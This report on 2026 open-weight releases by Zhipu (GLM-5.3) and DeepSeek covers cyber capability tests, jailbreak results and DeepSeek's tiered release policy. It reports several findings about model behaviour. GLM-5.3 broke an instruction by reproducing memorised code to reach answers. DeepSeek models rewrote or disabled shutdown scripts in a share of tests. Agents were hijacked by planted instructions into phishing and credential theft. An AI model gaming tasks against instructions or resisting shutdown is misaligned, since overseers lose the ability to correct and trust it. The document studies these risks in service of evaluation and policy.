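Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 as an online service on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, Zhipu limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users, under a scheme it called "trusted access".

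The danger came partly from Zhipu's own training choices. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement over it came from further training, which included practice at finding vulnerabilities. Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. According to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu had meant to teach the model to find flaws, but the model also became better at exploiting them than intended. Moonshot and Tencent, by contrast, cut or limited the cyberattack material in their models' training that autumn.

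*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that Zhipu said it had added several layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the weights, so any improvements Zhipu made to the screening and monitoring during the two weeks had no effect on downloaded copies.

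The delay also did not cover the whole GLM-5.3 family. Zhipu had already released the weights of a smaller version by 27 August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). It was released under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions. *GLM-5.3*, a blog post from the Italian technology firm noze, reports that users had downloaded the smaller version 441,348 times by 2 September, against 94,403 for the main model. A smaller model is usually less dangerous, but Zhipu released the more popular version before the announced end of the review.

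凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that Zhipu announced the release of the main model's weights on the evening of 28 August. noze dates the files to 25 August, which would make the delay eleven days instead of fourteen.

The licence lets almost anyone use, change and sell GLM-5.3. But a company that sells access to the model as a service must first pass a security review if its group revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve months. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how it works. The condition applies to only a few very large providers, which are also the most likely to have their own security teams. It doesn't apply to a criminal who downloads the file or a small host that runs the model without filters. The clause may matter more for business than for safety, because it gives Zhipu a say when a giant cloud company wants to sell access to GLM-5.3.

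### What outside testers found

On 17 September CAISI reported that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It estimated that the model trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story. The research group Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of cyber ability. But Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

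Irregular, a security firm that also tests OpenAI's models, ran GLM-5.3's official weights through 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). It moved between machines in the simulated networks and wrote and repaired its own tools. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

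In further tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. High scores for finding known flaws in public code, such as GLM-5.3's 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, may therefore partly reflect what the model remembers. Pogorelec notes that Irregular had also seen other developers' models rely on memorised code. But breaking an explicit rule is also a small example of the loss of control that Beijing warns about.

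On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute added a third government's result, finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Zhipu's own scores, so the jump in capability is not in serious dispute.

Anthropic made the sharpest criticism of the safeguards. On 29 September, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. AsiaOne reported that Anthropic also found GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, the Anthropic model whose release the company had restricted because of its hacking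 ability.

Anthropic sells competing models, keeps its own weights private and would benefit if governments restricted open-weight rivals, which the Trump administration was considering in August, according to Axios. The exact percentages deserve some caution for that reason, and because the wide range, 64% to 100%, suggests that the result depends heavily on the request and the technique. The comparison with Claude also reflects how the companies release their models, since Anthropic can add filters on its own servers.

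Tests by Irregular and CAISI support Anthropic's conclusion that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Irregular saw no refusals in 13 attack scenarios, and CAISI had seen none in ten exploit tasks with GLM-5.2. These tests counted refusals and did not measure how often a jailbreak works, so they do not confirm Anthropic's figures.

The capability results are the easiest to repeat. CAISI's July report describes its settings, budgets and benchmarks, and Zhipu's model card gives the number of tasks, time limits and network restrictions for its three cyber benchmarks. Anyone with enough computing power can download the weights and rerun the public tests. The card contains no safeguard results, but it has more information than Zhipu published for GLM-5.2 and partly fulfils the AIIA promise on disclosure.

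### Whether the release was responsible

Zhipu justifies publishing the weights by pointing to their use in cyber defence. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including flaws in operating systems and browser engines. Some were about 40 years old. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X, adding that such a world also needs "an open shield". In the same post, it admitted that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public.

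The vulnerability count shows that the model is useful to defenders, but not that releasing its weights helps them, because Zhipu announced the count before it released the main model's weights. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never offered as a download. Better evidence for openness comes from Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Axios reported that the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its own systems after American models declined to help. Strict safeguards can leave defenders without help when they need it most, and in this case an open-weight model was a working alternative.

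In July Lawfare, an American outlet on law and security, published a piece arguing that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an "unwinnable battle", so governments should put more effort into defending their systems. Even on this view, defenders need time to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes. Two weeks is a short head start compared with the roughly five months for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview by late September.

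The alarm may also have been excessive. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter pointed to a joint American and British test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. The model failed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome ExploitBench measures, on any of the benchmark's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20 such successes. But in Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 32.2% for Kimi K3, so Kimi K3's failure is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 would fail too.

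Opinions of the delay also differ. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying a release of weights, and saw it as a sign that Chinese practice was becoming more sophisticated. The delay did put Zhipu at a disadvantage in a fast-moving market, and the company drew attention to a danger it could have kept quiet about.

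However, Zhipu set the length of the delay before the review had produced any results. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Zhipu said on launch day that the weights would come out two weeks later. A company whose review could stop a release would normally leave the date open. Zhipu didn't say what findings would have led it to keep the weights private, and the model card doesn't report what the review found. The evidence shows that Zhipu delayed the release because of risk, but not that the review could have stopped it.

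The missing framework matters most in judging whether Zhipu broke its Seoul promise to hold back models that are too dangerous. Critics may say that it did so by publishing GLM-5.3, and the company can reply that the risk was tolerable. Neither side can prove its case, because Zhipu never said how much risk it would tolerate.

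## DeepSeek: from the US evaluation of 2025 to a release policy

DeepSeek signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024 and the following month released the weights of R1, the reasoning model that made it famous. It never joined the Seoul commitments, so it had not promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous. The best-known evidence about its safeguards came from a 2025 US government test. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy in which it acknowledged for the first time that some of its models may be too dangerous to release as open weights.

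### What CAISI measured in 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies.

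| Finding | DeepSeek model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker | R1-0528 | The US frontier models tested |
| Answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | R1-0528 | 8% for US models |
| Solved fewer software and cyber tasks; the best US model solved over 20% more | V3.1 | The best US model |
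| Repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models as a group | US models |

In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. The first two rows show results for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

Press accounts give other figures. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek complied with harmful requests in 95 to 100% of tests, against 5 to 12% for US models, but did not name the DeepSeek model. It also reported that hijacked agents tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models. The 37% figure is for the original R1. The numbers can all be correct because they cover different models and attacks.

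### Whether the results show bad faith

DeepSeek's safeguards were plainly weak in 2025. It doesn't follow that the company signed the pledge without meaning to keep it.

According to Ticong, CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own machines, so DeepSeek's server filters did not affect the results. As with CAISI's later test of GLM-5.2, this method is fair for an open-weight model but a poor guide to how the developer's own app behaves. It also makes the comparison with closed models uneven, because CAISI could only have reached GPT-5 and Opus 4 through their developers' services.

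The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for "malign foreign influence". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the results would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The measure of Communist Party narratives fits this purpose, but it does not show whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape human control. Chinese developers have little choice about political content, which the regulator tests before release.

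The harshest named critic was Eric Hartford, who makes models that don't refuse requests. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford (2025) called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He argued that it confused DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China, with the weights, which send no data when run locally. He is right about the difference, and he found no evidence in the report of a backdoor. But the jailbreak and hijacking results concern the model's behaviour, which stays the same wherever it runs. Hartford accepts that developers should worry about jailbreaks and attributes DeepSeek's weakness to spending less on safety training.

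One of the four American models in CAISI's comparison, gpt-oss, has open weights, so Hartford was wrong to complain that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, such as Meta's Llama. If the 8% average includes gpt-oss, open weights alone cannot explain the gap. His objection to private benchmarks is stronger, though outsiders can still try public jailbreaks on the same DeepSeek models.

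No public Chinese reply to the evaluation has come to light, though Chinese officials have objected to the politicisation of AI in general. The foreign ministry did so in February 2025, months before CAISI's report, according to Prensa Latina's *China highlights AI progress, rejects politicization of the sector*. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, did so again in 2026, in response to a separate accusation that Chinese companies had copied American models by training on their outputs.

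The danger from weak refusals also depends on the model's capability. A model that answers every malicious request adds little danger if its answers are no better than a web search. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek lagged furthest in software engineering and cyber tasks, which limited the harm its weak safeguards could do at the time.

DeepSeek's record is still not good. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI described DeepSeek's R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek could evidently train a model to avoid subjects the state cared about, yet the same model answered nearly all openly malicious requests after a common jailbreak. DeepSeek most likely worked hardest on the rules that officials enforced. This suggests that preventing severe misuse was a low priority, which is a weaker charge than bad faith. The results also don't prove that DeepSeek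 broke the AIIA text, which sets no minimum for resisting jailbreaks.

### Unpublished tests and the distance to the frontier

DeepSeek may have tested for severe risks without telling the public. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025 that the company had quietly completed a frontier risk evaluation, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and could not establish what the tests covered or when DeepSeek ran them.

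If the report is accurate, DeepSeek did more than its publications showed, but it still fell short of the AIIA promise to disclose each model's risks. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore non-profit, offered a commercial explanation. She said American companies publish risk reports partly to help raise money, while Chinese companies fear that admitting to a risk will put off regulators and investors.

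DeepSeek released its next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The evaluation measured capability and did not cover safeguards.

CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

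p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the results to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of hacking exercises, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

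CAISI, which chose its own tests before seeing any results, reported that DeepSeek's published scores put V4 Pro only about two months behind leading American models. But DeepSeek did not claim to have caught up. McGuire, in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, notes that DeepSeek's technical paper compared V4 with American models roughly half a year old. CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks. Because that result favors DeepSeek, it makes the agency's work harder to dismiss as propaganda.

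### Concordia AI's test of V4 Pro

DeepSeek released an updated V4 Pro on 13 August 2026, according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), and paid Concordia AI to test it. The results came out on 25 November, more than three months after the release and too late to warn early users. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two sides agreed the fee in advance. These are good terms for a commissioned test, though Concordia AI still has a stake in the framework it helped write.

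The evaluators tested the model with and without filters and compared it with the previous V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas tested: cyber offence, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

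Its safeguards were much less reassuring. When the evaluators adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Filters recovered 18 to 47 of those points.

In the shutdown test, the model rewrote the script meant to turn it off in 40% of relevant cases without filters and in 12% with them. The evaluators warned that the model often recognised this kind of test, so it may have behaved better than it would in real use, or treated the situation as fiction and behaved worse. The result is evidence of a bad tendency, but the model could not yet do much with it because it had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long.

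Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covered a different test, which made news in October. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with roots at Tsinghua University, ran it on another model, V4.1 Flash-1017. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

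The two headline figures are almost the same, but the lower figures measure different remedies. Concordia AI's 12% reflects the use of filters, which a person running the weights may not have, while Fangcun's 2% reflects an instruction that any user can add. The Fangcun result also suggests that the model resisted shutdown mainly to finish its task, since a fixed drive to survive would probably not have given way so easily to one instruction.

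### The policy of December 2026

On 3 December, about a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risk. The company accepted in the opening that frontier models may already show the potential to cause systemic harm, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reported. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

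*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will assess, in each area, what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Whether the safeguards are sufficient depends on how people will access the model, so DeepSeek will approve online services and open weights separately. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will also test every model intended for open release without server filters, as CAISI did in 2025.

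The conditions for releasing weights depend on how the model compares with others in each risk area.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Normal safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; DeepSeek considers a phased release; ethics committee approves |
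| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally; ethics committee approves |

In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek assesses how close the remaining risk comes to an unacceptable outcome. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that the policy refers to the red lines in version 2.0 of the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Because DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each area, a model with an average overall score could still be L3 for cyberattacks. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reported that DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

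The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and from teams including safety, legal, product and operations. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. DeepSeek also promised to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases. This separation protects the test results more than the final decision, which company employees still make.

DeepSeek will publish a model card with every release. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the card must include a summary of test results, including any from outside tests, and the reasons for releasing the model. If DeepSeek does this, it will come much closer to the disclosure it promised in 2024. The policy also goes beyond the AIIA commitments, because it allows DeepSeek to stop a release on the grounds of risk.

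### A bar that moves with rivals' releases

The tiers have no fixed boundaries, so the same model can fall into different tiers at different times. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement across many tests rather than a single score, but a simplified example using only ExploitBench, the test of building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, shows how this can happen. Suppose the best closed model scores 57.2%, and DeepSeek wants to release a model that scores 30%, or a stronger one that scores 50%.

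| Best open-weight model | Its score | Model scoring 30% | Model scoring 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 21.4% | L2 | L2 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 32.2% | L1 | L2 |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 54.4% | L1 | L1 |

The first score comes from CAISI and the other two from Zhipu. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In about ten weeks, both of DeepSeek's hypothetical models would have dropped to L1 without becoming any safer, and would no longer have needed a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

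L2 would also have shrunk from a range of nearly 36 points in June (21.4% to 57.2%) to less than three points by the end of August. The upper boundary moves too, because every stronger closed model raises the score at which L3 begins.

V4 Pro probably also went from L2 to L1. In April it was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, including on cyber tasks, and McGuire thought it was probably the best open model available. Under the later policy, it would have been L2 for cyberattacks. By November, Concordia AI found the updated version behind the best open-weight models in every area, which suggests it had dropped to L1.

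The case for a moving bar is that it measures the risk a release adds. If a criminal can already download GLM-5.3, a weaker model from DeepSeek would give them little new ability. Withholding it would deprive honest users of the model and hardly hinder the criminal. DeepSeek also promises to record both the extra risk from each release and the release's contribution to total risk, which should catch some cases that the tiers miss.

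The case against this policy is that DeepSeek's standard falls whenever a competitor is careless. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to attackers. Under DeepSeek's policy, that release makes the next model easier to publish. If every developer used this rule, each could cite the others' releases to justify its own while the overall danger kept rising, and no capability would be too dangerous for L1.

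A less capable model can also add risk if it is cheaper or more popular, so comparing capabilities alone would miss some of the risk. Fangcun reported that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a large online marketplace for AI models, in the week after its release.

Only L3 requires a safety margin, and DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of that margin. The model card should give the main reasons for a release, but outsiders may not be able to check how DeepSeek measured the margin or whether it was large enough. A fixed limit, such as never releasing weights that can carry out a specified kind of attack unaided, would be easier to check and would not change when a rival released a stronger model.

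### Whether open release fits with concern about risk

DeepSeek still intends to publish weights. It argues that this speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect its models, keeps users' data on their own machines and makes the world less dependent on a few suppliers. It also expects defenders to adapt open models to their own systems. Even Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people who secure software.

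The main objection to releasing weights openly is that nobody can recall them. Another is that each strong open release leaves defenders less time to prepare; UK AISI sees the gap between closed and open models as time in which they can do so.

A developer can therefore release model weights openly and still be concerned about risk, as long as it is willing to stop releasing them at some level of capability. For models well behind the frontier, DeepSeek can reasonably argue that the benefits outweigh the small added danger. That argument fails for a model that matches the best closed systems, because no comparable weights are already public. DeepSeek's L3 rule reflects this difference, but it had been public for only two days by 5 December 2026, and 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

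Loss of control is the hardest risk to reconcile with open weights. If DeepSeek found a dangerous tendency after release, such as much stronger shutdown resistance than V4 Pro showed, it could publish a corrected model and warn people, but it could not make anyone replace the old one.
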